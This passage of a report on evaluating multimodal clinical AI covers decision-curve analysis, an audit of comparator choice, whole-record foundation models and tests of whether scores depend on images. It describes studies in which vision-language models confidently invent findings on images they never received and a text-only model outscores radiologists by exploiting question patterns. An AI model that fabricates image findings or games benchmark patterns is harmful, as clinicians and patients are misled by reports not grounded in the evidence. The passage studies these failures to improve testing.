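$$\text{Net benefit} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n}\times\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

$TP$ and $FP$ are the numbers of flagged patients with and without the condition, and $n$ is the total number of patients. The threshold $p_t$ is the risk at which a doctor would act, for example by ordering an ultrasound scan of the heart for a breathless patient. A doctor who orders the scan at a risk of 20% accepts four unnecessary scans for each case found, so the formula subtracts a quarter of a case (0.20/0.80 = 0.25) for each false alarm.

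In an invented group of 1,000 patients, 200 have heart failure. The numbers flagged are roughly what models with AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.87 could achieve. The combined model correctly flags 166 patients and wrongly flags 200. With each false positive weighted at 0.25, its net benefit is 166/1,000 − (200/1,000 × 0.25) = 0.116.

| Policy | Flagged, with heart failure | Flagged, without it | Net benefit |
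|---|---|---|---|
| Scan nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scan everybody | 200 | 800 | 0 |
| Follow the clinical-only model | 160 | 240 | 0.100 |
| Follow the combined model | 166 | 200 | 0.116 |

The X-ray raises net benefit by 0.016, which is worth as much as finding 16 more cases per 1,000 patients with no extra unnecessary scans. (The model actually finds 6 more cases and avoids 40 scans, and those 40 are worth 10 cases at this doctor's exchange rate.)

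Whether that gain justifies adding the source depends on its cost. If all 1,000 patients needed an X-ray just for the model, the hospital would take about 63 X-rays for each case-equivalent gained. Breathless patients usually have an X-ray anyway, so using it here adds almost no cost. A genetic test or a CT scan would add more. Someone also has to order the added test, and the result has to arrive before the decision, as Feng points out.

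Net benefit depends on calibration, or how closely predicted risks match what happens. If a model gives a group of patients a 20% risk but only 5% of them have the condition, a doctor who uses 20% as the threshold for ordering a scan will order far too many. Doctors also differ about the right threshold, so researchers usually plot net benefit over a range of thresholds, a method called decision-curve analysis.

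The calculation is attractive because it can be done entirely from stored records. The main weakness of relying on them is that the calculation has to assume doctors follow the model's suggestions, when they might ignore them or might already have ordered the scan.

### What 177 studies reported

Feng's October 2026 audit shows how often researchers follow these steps. It covers 177 studies, including 81 from an earlier systematic review whose search ended in January 2025. For newer work, Feng searched PubMed up to September 2026, found 926 records, and used a language model to sort them by title and abstract. Feng then randomly sampled both the accepted and the rejected records, because papers often report the comparison with a single-source model only in the full text. Of the sampled studies, 96 qualified. Feng weighted them to represent all 926 records, so the percentages for recent studies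 are estimates.

Each study contributed one comparison, between the multimodal model its researchers had designated as their main one and the strongest single-source model on the same patients. Feng never chose the multimodal model by its score, since that would have favoured lucky results.

The multimodal model performed better in 88.6% of studies. In the 127 studies that reported AUROCs for both models being compared, the median gain was 0.042, and the middle half of the gains ranged from 0.020 to 0.100. About 7% of these studies found no gain. The largest gain, 0.532, came from a study of 18 patients in which the image-only model had an AUROC of 0.26, far worse than guessing.

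Gains averaged 0.046 in studies where the researchers had fitted a separate model to every source, compared with 0.080 in the rest. After adjusting for test-set size, external validation and period, Feng estimated the difference at 0.030 (95% interval 0.005 to 0.056).

The studies in the two groups may differ in other ways, so Feng also looked within studies. For the 78 studies that had a model for every source, Feng calculated the gain researchers would have reported if they had never built the strongest of those models. The average gain would have more than doubled, from 0.046 to 0.108. Removing the best comparator can't shrink the gain, so only the size of the increase is informative. A less extreme omission, in which researchers model only one source and pick it at random, would have raised the average by 0.035 to about 0.081, almost exactly what the incompletely tested studies reported.

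A model using only coded clinical data was the best single-source model, or tied for best, in 27 of the 60 studies that included one. An image-only model is therefore often the wrong baseline for a multimodal system, as in the invented example.

Strong comparators also leave less room for improvement. The median gain was 0.127 where the comparator's AUROC was 0.70 or lower and 0.023 where it was above 0.90. A large gain can come from a useful new source or from a weak comparator, so the comparator's AUROC should be reported beside the gain.

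Beyond the gain itself, reporting was sparse.

| What the researchers did | 81 earlier studies | Recent studies (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted a separate model to every source | 69.1% | 46.0% |
| Gave an uncertainty for the gain | 46.9% | 41.2% |
| Tested the gain at another site or in another population | 28.4% | 20.9% |
| Checked calibration | 16.0% | 26.5% |
| Analysed usefulness for decisions | 9.9% | 24.1% |
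| Tested the model with a whole modality missing | 3.7% | 7.2% |
| Measured the cost or burden of the added source | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Evaluated the model prospectively | 0% | 0% |

The first row is the most worrying because fewer researchers now fit the extra models, which takes little work once they hold the data. More researchers now run decision analyses, but mostly in studies without a full set of comparators. Only about 4% of all studies included a decision analysis, external validation and a calibration check.

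Only 12 of the 177 studies tested what happens when a whole modality is missing. The previous section described several methods for handling such gaps, but a hospital will rarely find evidence of how a particular prediction model performs when a patient hasn't had the scan.

Sixteen studies recruited patients prospectively, but the researchers generated the predictions afterwards, so Feng did not count these studies as prospective evaluations. Feng found no silent trials, which would have counted. In a silent trial, the model runs on live patients while the people treating them can't see its output.

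About 85% of the studies with neither a decision analysis nor a prospective evaluation still said the model could be useful in the clinic or would improve care. Outright claims of improved care rose from 3.7% of the earlier studies to about 14% of the recent ones. These claims were most common in studies with a decision-curve analysis, which suggests that some researchers treat a net-benefit curve as proof that patients do better.

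Feng coded the audit's studies alone, but a second reviewer independently recoded 36 of them and agreed with Feng in 94% of cases on whether every source had its own model. The difference between well and poorly compared studies is less certain when Feng estimates it from medians, because that interval includes zero. Researchers who find no gain may not publish, so the true typical gain could be below 0.042.

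The more serious limit for anyone judging a foundation model is that only seven of the 177 studies concerned a foundation model or a large language model. Most of the others concerned conventional, comparatively small models built for one task. Half of the recent studies had test sets of 150 patients or fewer, and only four studies used sound or video. The audit is therefore good evidence about how researchers test the combination of scans and clinical data, but weak evidence about how much a large pretrained model would gain from notes or a recorded consultation. A hospital told of a gain of 0.10 still has good reason to ask which comparator the developer left out.

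### Models of the whole record

Apollo is one of the largest attempts so far to put most of a patient's record into one model. In *A multimodal and temporal foundation model for virtual patient representations*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) used 25 billion records on 7.2 million patients from one US hospital system, covering more than three decades. They count 28 modalities, but they divide the data more finely than this report does, so diagnoses, drugs and laboratory results can each count as one. Apollo compresses each patient's coded events, clinical text and images into a single representation, which researchers can use for many predictions without retraining the model.

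Zhang and colleagues tested their model on 322 tasks, using data from 1.4 million patients held out of training. In 95 tasks, the model had to predict a new disease up to five years ahead. Others covered disease progression (78), treatment response (59), side effects of treatment (17) and hospital operations (12). The remaining 61 were searches, such as finding similar patients.

In an earlier evaluation with 246 prediction tasks, Apollo's mean AUROC was 0.77. It outperformed predictions from age and sex, predictions from clinical text, and models trained for each task. However, the mean hides differences between tasks. CAP Today's *Pathology informatics selected abstracts* (2026) highlights an AUROC of 0.87 for death from melanoma and a balanced accuracy of 0.97 for dependence on dialysis in hospital. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of cases the model detects and the share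 of non-cases it correctly rules out. Dialysis usually follows a long run of worsening kidney results, so a fair comparison model for that task would also have access to those results.

Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark scores, lists Apollo's AUROC beside two baselines on its pages *New disease onset prediction (Atrial Fibrillation) on MGB-7M (test)* and *Acute Myocardial Infarction Onset Prediction on MGB-7M (test)*. One baseline uses only age and sex. The other is labeled "Last Progress", which apparently means the patient's most recent progress note.

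| Outcome | Age and sex | Latest note | Apollo | Gain over the stronger baseline | Gain over the weaker baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) within 5 years | 0.755 | 0.669 | 0.771 | 0.016 | 0.102 |
| Heart attack within 1 year | 0.675 | 0.715 | 0.817 | 0.102 | 0.142 |

These figures are second-hand and cover only 2 of the 322 tasks, so they can't represent the whole evaluation. But they show the problem from the invented example in a real model. For atrial fibrillation, comparing Apollo only with the note would show a gain of 0.102, even though age and sex alone come within 0.016 of Apollo's score. For heart attacks, the fuller record clearly helps. The stronger baseline also differs between the two diseases, so a tester can't choose one comparator in advance and use it for every task.

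Neither baseline isolates the contribution of the images. To measure it, Zhang and colleagues would need to compare Apollo with an otherwise identical model that had the codes and text but no scans. They did use feature attribution, which estimates how much each input pushed a prediction up or down, and found that the influential inputs made clinical sense. Attribution helps a doctor judge whether a prediction is plausible, but it doesn't measure what an input adds, because two sources can carry the same information. If the report and the X-ray both show fluid in the lungs, a model may use both but predict just as well without one of them.

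The 1.4 million test patients also came from the hospital system that supplied the training data, so the test was not external validation. The large test set gives precise estimates only for that hospital system. CAP Today adds that hospitals differ in their patients, laboratory workflows, scanners and reporting habits, and treats Apollo's performance elsewhere as an open question.

*NOAH*, released in September 2026, is smaller and is designed to generate a patient's future record as well as summarise the past. It draws on 559 million events from 299,000 patients in the MIMIC datasets, a widely used public collection from one Boston hospital. The model takes in medical images, continuous signals, coded events and written records. It can forecast later events and simulate what would happen if a treatment were different.

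The model's developers report strong results when they use its patient representations to predict clinical outcomes, 15 broad disease categories and 29 coexisting conditions. If a condition is already in the input, however, the test measures how well the model retains the record, not how well it predicts future conditions. The simulated treatments need even more caution because doctors give stronger drugs to sicker patients, so a model that learns from their choices may forecast that the stronger drug makes people worse.

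Percival, a model from the University of Pennsylvania's health system, starts with CT scans. *Generalizable CT Vision-Language Modeling for Population Health and Disease Risk* describes contrastive training on more than 400,000 pairs of scans and reports, followed by an analysis of data from over 20,000 people outside the training set. The scan vectors were associated with body size, several laboratory results and many diagnoses, including some that doctors don't normally look for on CT. They also contained information about later disease.

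Percival is an AI model meant to find disease on CT scans that doctors ordered for another reason. Penn Medicine's *AI model can uncover unseen health issues in CT scans* (2026) reports that it flagged pancreatic cancer, cirrhosis and bacterial pneumonia more reliably than TotalSegmentator, a tool that outlines organs on scans. Both tools use the scan, so the comparison doesn't show what the scan adds to the health record, which a hospital would want to know. Percival also picks up chronic kidney disease, but a cheap blood test already does that, and many patients who have a CT scan have had that test. The case for using the scan is stronger for pancreatic cancer, which routine blood tests often miss. Percival is still in preclinical testing, and its developers hope to try it in the clinic early in 2027.

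### Scores that repeated diagnoses inflate

Forecasts from records have another weakness, even when models use only codes. Once a doctor has recorded a chronic disease, the same code tends to reappear at later visits, so a model can score well by predicting that patients will keep the diseases they already have.

In an invented group of 1,000 patients, 90 already have a heart failure code. Over the next year, 80 of those 90 receive the code again, and 20 other patients receive it for the first time. A crude rule gives a high score to anyone who already has the code and a low score to everyone else. Its AUROC across all 1,000 patients is 0.89, which looks excellent. But the rule gives the same score to all 910 patients without an earlier code, so its AUROC among them is 0.50. It cannot identify the 20 new cases, which a doctor would most want to know about.

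Rajamohan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models for Clinical Records at Health System Scale*, call this a key pitfall in evaluating such models. They trained a model to predict the events of a patient's next visit and adjusted the training to discourage it from simply repeating earlier events. They then tested how well it predicted new cases of dementia and knee osteoarthritis within two and five years. Without any training for those tasks, it performed about as well as a model pretrained with another method and then tuned for them.

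A follow-up, *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction* (2026), penalizes predictions of an event in proportion to how often it already appears in the patient's history. Its developers also tested the model on EHRSHOT, a public benchmark from a different health system, which few of the studies in Feng's audit did.

Even when the training changes, the test still has to separate new diagnoses from old ones. *Sequence models reveal diagnosis accumulation pathways beyond comorbidity burden* (2026) does this by setting a starting date in 2010. For each group of diseases, it scores only patients who had no diagnosis from that group by then, and follows them until 2014. It also compares its model with a baseline that uses age, sex and the patient's existing burden of disease. This baseline is harder to beat than one based on age and sex alone, which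 can't use repeated codes and so would make the new model's advantage look larger. The model still improved on the baseline overall, though by different amounts for different kinds of disease.

Even a first code is recorded after the disease has started. The 67-year-old had a prescription for a water tablet, so a doctor may have suspected heart failure months before anyone recorded it. A model that predicts her first heart failure code from that prescription has partly detected the doctor's suspicion. A stricter test would also exclude patients who already take drugs for the disease, or ignore diagnoses in the first few months after the starting date. Either change would probably lower the score but bring the result closer to what a hospital means by a forecast.

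## Checking that a test score depends on the image

A tester can measure how much a score depends on the images by removing them, leaving every question unchanged, and running the test again. This check is needed because the text of a question about a scan often gives away the answer. If the question mentions that a 67-year-old patient sleeps on three pillows and has a raised BNP, a model can answer "fluid in the lungs" without seeing the X-ray.

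Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, ran this check on leading general-purpose models. A mirage, in their usage, is a confident description of an image that the model never received. The mirage rate is the share of questions about a missing image that a model answers without mentioning that the image is missing or expressing any doubt. The mirage score compares accuracy on a benchmark with and without its images:

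$$\text{Mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}} \times 100\%$$

### How much of a score survives without images

MedXpertQA has 2,000 hard medical questions with images. GPT-5.1 answered 43.9% of them (877) correctly without the images and 65.5% with them. Its mirage score, which is the accuracy without images divided by the accuracy with them, is 67%.

The formula behind that figure doesn't correct for lucky guesses. Each question has five options, so guessing alone gives an accuracy of 20%. Subtracting 20 points from both accuracies lowers the ratio to 52%. The distortion is worse on yes-or-no questions, where a model that scored 75% with images and 50% by guessing without them would also get a mirage score of 67%.

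Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, three of them medical. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without images. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones near the top of that range. One of the general benchmarks, MMMU-Pro, excludes questions that text-only models could solve, yet three of the models still answered 45–50% of its questions correctly without images.

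In the paper's own counts, Gemini 3 Pro answered 37.9% of MedXpertQA questions correctly without images and 77.8% with them, so the images added slightly more accuracy than the model had without them. This conflicts with the paper's statement that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them. The counts may come from a separate run, but they suggest that Gemini 3 Pro, the newest of the Google models, depended on images more than the averages imply.

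Much of Gemini 2.5 Pro's large lead over MedGemma on MedXpertQA probably comes from medical knowledge and skill with exam questions, so the lead is weak evidence of how well it reads scans. In Asadi and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 49.2% without any images, more than the larger MedGemma model had scored with them.

### Inventing an image, or guessing without one

To measure the mirage rate, Asadi and colleagues wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions about images that were never supplied. The questions cover 20 categories, including chest X-rays, skin lesions and number plates. They sent the questions to GPT-5, Gemini and Claude models from 2025 with no other instructions, and had GPT-5 judge whether each answer said the image was missing or expressed any uncertainty. Averaged over the categories, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the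 time. When the researchers added a routine instruction to rely on the visual evidence, the rate rose to 90–100% for most of the models.

Some of the answers were very detailed. GPT-5 wrote a normal chest X-ray report in the standard format. Gemini 3 Pro found a large acute stroke on a brain scan and named the artery. When asked what tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

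The exact rates are uncertain because they depend on an automated judge. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) checked the same judging prompt, run on a smaller model, against human labels. The judge caught nearly all the mirages, but the human labellers agreed with fewer than half of its flags. The test included unrelated images, which are harder to judge than missing ones, so the error on Phantom-0 may well be smaller.

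Invented findings also tend to indicate disease. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of image without supplying any of them: a chest X-ray, a brain MRI, a heart tracing, a pathology slide and a photograph of a mole. They made each request 200 times. "Normal" and no diagnosis were common answers, but diseases together outnumbered them. The diseases included heart attacks and melanoma, which need urgent action. The test covered only one model, and asking for a "final diagnosis" encourages it to name a disease. Ahmed and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. People save and publish images because they show something noteworthy, so a model that invents the most likely image will tend to invent an abnormal one.

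The wording of the request also changes the score. Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on the same questions without images in two ways. In one, they didn't mention that the image was missing. In the other, they told the model it was missing and asked for a best guess. Accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks when they asked for a guess. On MMMU-Pro, it was lower in 23 of 30 subjects and higher in five.

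Asadi and colleagues suspect that when the model answers as if an image were present, it uses hidden patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when told to guess. They did not look inside the model, so this remains a hypothesis. Whatever the explanation, benchmark designers often screen out questions that can be answered without the image by telling a model to guess, and they probably miss many of them. For this reason, *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026), which tests models on Polish medical exams, leaves out the images without telling the models.

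A tester must also decide how to score a refusal. In *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese licensing exams, models from the GPT-5 family sometimes left the answer blank and explained that the figure was missing. Counting these blanks as wrong lowers the score without images and makes the images look more important than they are. *JMed48k* also reports the results excluding refused questions and the accuracy the model reaches when forced to guess.

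### A text-only model that outscored radiologists

ReXVQA contains about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies from four US health systems. Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5, a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 of the public questions and answers. On the held-out test questions, it beat every leading multimodal model they compared it with, and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations describing X-rays it had not received.

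The model could not have memorised the test during its original training, because its developers released it about nine months before ReXVQA appeared. It must have learned patterns in how the questions and options go together. For example, if correct options tended to be more carefully worded, 100,000 examples would be plenty for the model to learn that. Asadi and colleagues suspect that using language models to help write a benchmark introduces such patterns.

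The radiologists had no such training. They were trying to read the X-rays, while the text-only model had learned patterns in the test questions, so the result doesn't mean that a small language model knows more about chests than a radiologist does. A high score on ReXVQA, especially from a model trained on its public questions, is poor evidence that the model can read X-rays. A developer who reports such a score should also report the score of a text-only model trained on the same questions.

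### Removing the questions that give themselves away

Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, a method for repairing existing benchmarks. The tester runs every model being compared without images and removes from the benchmark any question that at least one of them answers correctly. The tester can also train a text-only model on the benchmark's patterns and remove the questions it answers correctly. The models being compared then answer the remaining questions with the images restored.

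In their trial with three models, which skipped the optional step, about three-quarters of the questions disappeared.

| Benchmark | Questions before and after | GPT-5.1, % correct | Gemini 2.5 Pro, % correct | Gemini 3 Pro, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 1,042 → 240 | 61.5 → 15.4 | 63.5 → 22.1 | 68.8 → 23.2 |
| MedXpertQA | 2,000 → 514 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 77.8 → 52.3 |
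| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 1,730 → 428 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 68.0 → 68.2 | 81.0 → 72.8 |

The main weakness is that the cleaned set depends on which models are compared. Adding a fourth model removes more questions and changes every model's score, so readers can't compare cleaned scores across papers. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge this and offer the method only for ranking the models being compared.

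Lucky guesses make the problem worse. Even if every question in a five-option benchmark needed its image, B-Clean would remove 49% of the questions when three models guessed independently, because at least one model would guess the right answer to each of those questions. With six models, it would remove 74%.

The remaining questions are also a biased sample, because the text led every model to a wrong answer on them. The cleaned score can therefore understate how well a model uses the image. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from random guessing. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places on two benchmarks, but the new order depends on about ten questions in MedXpertQA and five in MMMU-Pro, so the change could easily be chance.

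Varying the number of images avoids some of this. *Medical Thinking with Multiple Images* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of 720 radiology teaching cases, with about eight images each, that excludes cases text-only models could solve. Accuracy rose steadily as models received more of a case's images, which is good evidence that their answers depended on the images. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached only 57.2% accuracy.

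### How well current models use the image

B-Clean also provides evidence that models can use images. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 72.8% of the surviving MMMU-Pro questions when given the images, although all three models had failed those questions without them. Asadi and colleagues do not claim that models never use images, only that ordinary benchmark scores cannot show whether a model does.

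In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked eight openly available systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions. A text-only version of MedGemma scored 55.3%, ahead of two of the five multimodal models. One of those two, LLaVA-Med, answered yes to every question. On a block of questions where every finding was present, the text-only model scored 91.8%, mostly by answering yes.

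The models ranked differently on the questions that needed the X-ray. The best multimodal model, Gemma 4 26B, had a balanced accuracy of 63.4%, about ten points above the text-only model. It used the image, but not much, since giving the same answer every time scores 50%. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

Those models were fairly small. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, tested nine commercial models current in November 2026, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. When they replaced the scan with a plain grey picture, no model reported the finding, and all nine asked for a better image. The newest models did far better on this narrow point than those of 2025, but their instructions gave them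 the option of asking for a better image, and Phantom-0 did not offer that option.

The harder test kept the scan and removed only the lesion. Gurram and colleagues used software to paint over each lesion with matching tissue, and made a control image by painting over a patch of the same shape elsewhere. A model that uses the lesion should change its answer when the lesion is removed and keep it for the control image. The models were right on 83–89% of the images that still showed a lesion, but they still reported one in 41–62% of the images from which it had been removed. The gap in the models' responses between the two kinds of edit ranged from 0.27 to 0.47, where 1 is a perfect score and 0 means the model ignores the lesion.

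Incomplete editing explains part of this. A radiologist or gastroenterologist, not told which images were edited, saw the finding in 16 of 36 erased images. In the 20 images these specialists judged clear, the models still reported the finding 43% of the time (95% interval 32% to 56%). Twenty images is a small sample and the expert reading is unfinished, but the result is hard to explain unless something else in the image or the question was often enough to prompt the answer.

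Gurram and colleagues also trained a small model on such edited pictures, and it wrongly reported only 9.6% of the erased lesions as still present. But it did no better than the original model on 103 pairs of unedited frames from colonoscopy videos, where one frame in each pair showed a polyp and the other did not. A developer can evidently train a model for this kind of test without improving its performance on ordinary images.

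For perception in general, the most recent evidence comes from everyday pictures. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs that aren't steaming. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models were right 96–98% of the time on a single try. But when they had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, they managed it for only 86% of groups on average. (A model that was right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 16 right in 85% of groups.)

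Errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects, made up 73% of the wrong answers. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort increased its all-correct rate from 55% to 98% in mathematics but only from 67% to 70% in vision. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest rate in vision, at 90%.

Kelly and colleagues chose questions that some earlier model had failed, so models should do better in ordinary use. None of the pictures is a scan, and skill at interpreting everyday objects such as mugs may not transfer to radiology. GPT-6 Astra was more reliable than Gemini 4 Argon on the everyday pictures (74% against 67%), but it also reported more of the erased lesions (59% against 41%). A hospital therefore can't use a general vision score to choose a model for radiology.

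### When an upload fails

Suppose the 67-year-old's X-ray fails to upload, but the request still asks the model to describe it alongside her blood results. The model might report shadowing at the base of both lungs because her BNP makes that likely, and the description would be correct. Her doctor would think the X-ray had confirmed the blood test, when the model had only inferred the shadowing from the blood test.

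Asadi and colleagues found that models detected a missing image more often in chat apps than through the programming interfaces that hospital software would use. Even in the apps, the models seemed to stop detecting it when the message text indicated one attachment, as could happen after a failed upload.

Ahmed and colleagues trace the problem to the reliance on text that joint training encourages. They compare the lowest loss a model can reach while ignoring the images, $L_{\text{text}}$, with the lowest it can reach while using them, $L_{\text{best}}$:

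$$L_{\text{text}} - L_{\text{best}} = I(A;V\mid Q)$$

The right-hand side is the information that the image $V$ gives about the answer $A$ once the question $Q$ is known. If an X-ray shows for certain whether a patient has a finding, ignoring it raises the average loss per answer by 0.69 nats when half of all patients have the finding, but by only 0.20 nats when 5% do. Training therefore does less to discourage ignoring the image when the finding is rare. Ordinary training data also contain no questions with missing images, so the model isn't taught to decline to answer them.

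Ahmed and colleagues gave ten open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters blank pictures, wrong pictures of the right kind, and unrelated pictures. The models answered as if the picture were valid in 45–88% of cases. Further training on ordinary, valid examples raised one model's rate from 45% to 96%. A hospital that tunes an open model on its own labelled scans could therefore remove whatever tendency the model had to reject invalid pictures.

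They then added blank and wrong images to the training data, with a refusal as the correct answer, which cut the rate to 3–18%. But the models also refused some valid images, between 4% and 25% of them in four training runs of one model and 44% in one run of another. The hardest errors to catch were still wrong images of the right kind, which in a hospital would be another patient's chest X-ray.

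An easier measure is to let the model respond that the image is missing or inadequate. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 was more likely than its predecessors to invent answers about missing images, partly because some prompts required only a number as the answer. In Ahmed and colleagues' tests, an instruction to answer directly doubled one model's rate of invented answers from 45% to 90%. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) covered the main skin lesion in 200 photographs and asked the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma for a diagnosis. The model declined in only 12% of cases, but in 72% when the prompt told it to describe the picture first.

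Before the model runs, ordinary software should check that a readable image has arrived and belongs to the right patient. This is more dependable than relying on the model to flag a problem. A hospital can then test the model by sending requests with no image, a blank image and another patient's image. These tests should use the same prompt and output format as daily work, because a model that flags a problem in free text may have no way to do so in a form with only one box for the diagnosis.

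## Why the sources disagree and what the right answer then is

Suppose the 67-year-old's new X-ray shows shadowing at the base of both lungs, but a note in her record with today's date says "chest X-ray clear". Someone may have copied that sentence from a note from fourteen months ago. Or a doctor may have looked at today's X-ray and missed the shadowing, in which case the note is a second opinion on the same image. A model should treat the note differently in each case, and a tester has to know which case applies before marking the model's answer right or wrong.

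### What goes wrong in real records

Researchers have measured how often most kinds of disagreement arise. They counted different things (words, notes, reports, patients), so the rates below can't meaningfully be ranked or added up.

Much of the text in health records is copied from earlier notes. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, compared 104 million notes from one US health system with earlier text about the same patients and found that 50.1% of the words were duplicates. The share rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. Much of that text is presumably still true, such as the record of a past operation. But Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, checked the copied passages in 173 intensive care notes against recent reports, results and drug orders, and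 found 521 errors, with at least one in 86% of the notes. Most were omissions, and 58 were statements that were no longer true. Of the 521 errors, 71 concerned imaging. In one note, a doctor had carried forward "No new imaging" from two days earlier, although the patient had had two X-rays in the past day. A single reviewer did the checking. The error rate is probably lower outside intensive care, because intensive care patients change faster than most.

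Wrong-patient errors are much rarer. *Interpreting Radiographs with Concurrently Obtained Patient Photographs* cites at least 67 in 1.7 million examinations at one large hospital, a lower bound of about 1 in 25,000. When a hospital began photographing patients alongside their portable X-rays, staff noticed one mix-up in the first 350 examinations and a second within the first 8,000. *Patient Re-Identification Based on Deep Metric Learning in Trunk Computed Tomography Images* cites a rate of 0.075% for misfiled X-rays, about 19 times the lower bound. Confusing left and right is more common. *Detecting Laterality Errors in Combined Radiographic Studies* (Weng, Chou and colleagues, 2025) found clear wrong-side errors in 1.2% of 10,000 X-ray reports from examinations where the doctor's order had named a side.

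Radiologists' reports contain other errors. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, found that 4.6% of 95,582 reports from a Chinese hospital had an error visible in the text alone, such as describing a clear fracture line and then concluding that there was no definite fracture. Senior radiologists had already reviewed all of these reports. According to *Revealing the most common reporting errors through data mining*, the words that supervisors most often changed in trainees' drafts were "one", "none", "right" and "left".

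Wang and colleagues' reviewers did not see the images, so a tumour missing from the whole report did not count as an error. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites an error rate of 3–5% in daily work and about 30% when researchers look back at old imaging studies. Hindsight explains some of that gap. In one study the paper lists, readers reviewed earlier mammograms of women who later had breast cancer. They found signs of cancer in 41% when they did not know about the later cancer and in 75% when they did.

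Patients often disagree with their charts. Bell, Delbanco and colleagues surveyed 22,889 people who had read their own notes (*Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors*, 2020). About 21% said they had found a mistake, and 42% of those called it serious. One patient had complained of difficulty breathing for over three months, but the notes described normal breathing at every visit. Only 22% of patients who received the survey answered it, and those with a complaint may have been more likely to reply.

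Direct observation avoids that problem. *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019) used observers and audio recordings to check nine trainee doctors' notes from 180 emergency consultations. It confirmed only 38.5% of the body systems that the doctors had documented asking about, and 53.2% of those they had documented examining. Many notes used a blanket phrase meaning that everything else was normal, and ignoring that phrase raises the first figure to 54.2%. The unsupported entries mostly concerned parts of the body unrelated to the complaint. For patients with chest pain or breathlessness, observers failed to confirm 4 of 38 documented heart and lung examinations, compared with 22 of 26 examinations of the ears, nose and throat. So "lungs clear" in a breathless patient's note deserves more trust than "ears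 normal", at least if these doctors are typical.

Charts also leave things out. In *Who are the patients being offered the faecal immunochemical test*, patients reported a median of five symptoms and their GPs recorded one. *Lost in transcription* found that notes of surgical ward rounds omitted nearly a third of the most important discussion. But the patient isn't always the better source. *Discordance Between Electronic Health Records and Self-Reported Data* (Mojtahedi, Bolourian and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement between the two using kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.66 for colorectal cancer but only 0.33 for traumatic brain injury, a diagnosis the patient may never have been told and the hospital may never have coded.

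Finally, the sources can disagree even when none of them contains an error. *Diagnostic imaging modalities in Dyspnoea and suspected acute heart failure*, a meta-analysis, concludes that a normal chest X-ray cannot reliably exclude acute heart failure, because X-rays miss too much of the fluid it causes. *Diagnosis of Acute Heart Failure in the Emergency Department* (Long, Koyfman and Gottlieb, 2019) reports similar limits for physical examination. A note can therefore correctly record heart failure while a radiologist correctly reports the same patient's X-ray as normal.

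### Weighing a film against a note

An ideal reader would weigh each source by how well it separates patients with heart failure from those without it. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which is how often a finding occurs in patients with the condition divided by how often it occurs in those without it.

The numbers here are invented. Of breathless patients like the 67-year-old, 30% have heart failure. Shadowing at both lung bases is four times as common in those who have it, so the film has a likelihood ratio of 4. A doctor's note that says "heart failure unlikely" has a likelihood ratio of 0.4. The reader turns 30% into odds, multiplies, and turns the result back into a probability:

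$$\frac{0.30}{0.70}\times 4\times 0.4\approx 0.69,\qquad \frac{0.69}{1+0.69}\approx 41\%$$

The film alone would have raised the estimate to 63%, and the note pulls it back to 41%.

That is correct if the doctor examined her and had not seen the film. But the doctor may instead have written the note after only a glance at the same X-ray. Doctors who work this way write "heart failure unlikely" for 90% of clear films and for the 15% of films with shadowing in which they overlook the shadowing. Across all patients, their notes also have a likelihood ratio of 0.4, so the two kinds of note look equally informative. The table covers 1,000 patients.

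| Group | With heart failure | Without it | Share with heart failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Film shows shadowing | 240 | 140 | 63% |
| Shadowing, and an "unlikely" note from a doctor who examined the patient | 72 | 105 | 41% |
| Shadowing, and an "unlikely" note from a doctor who only glanced at the film | 36 | 21 | 63% |

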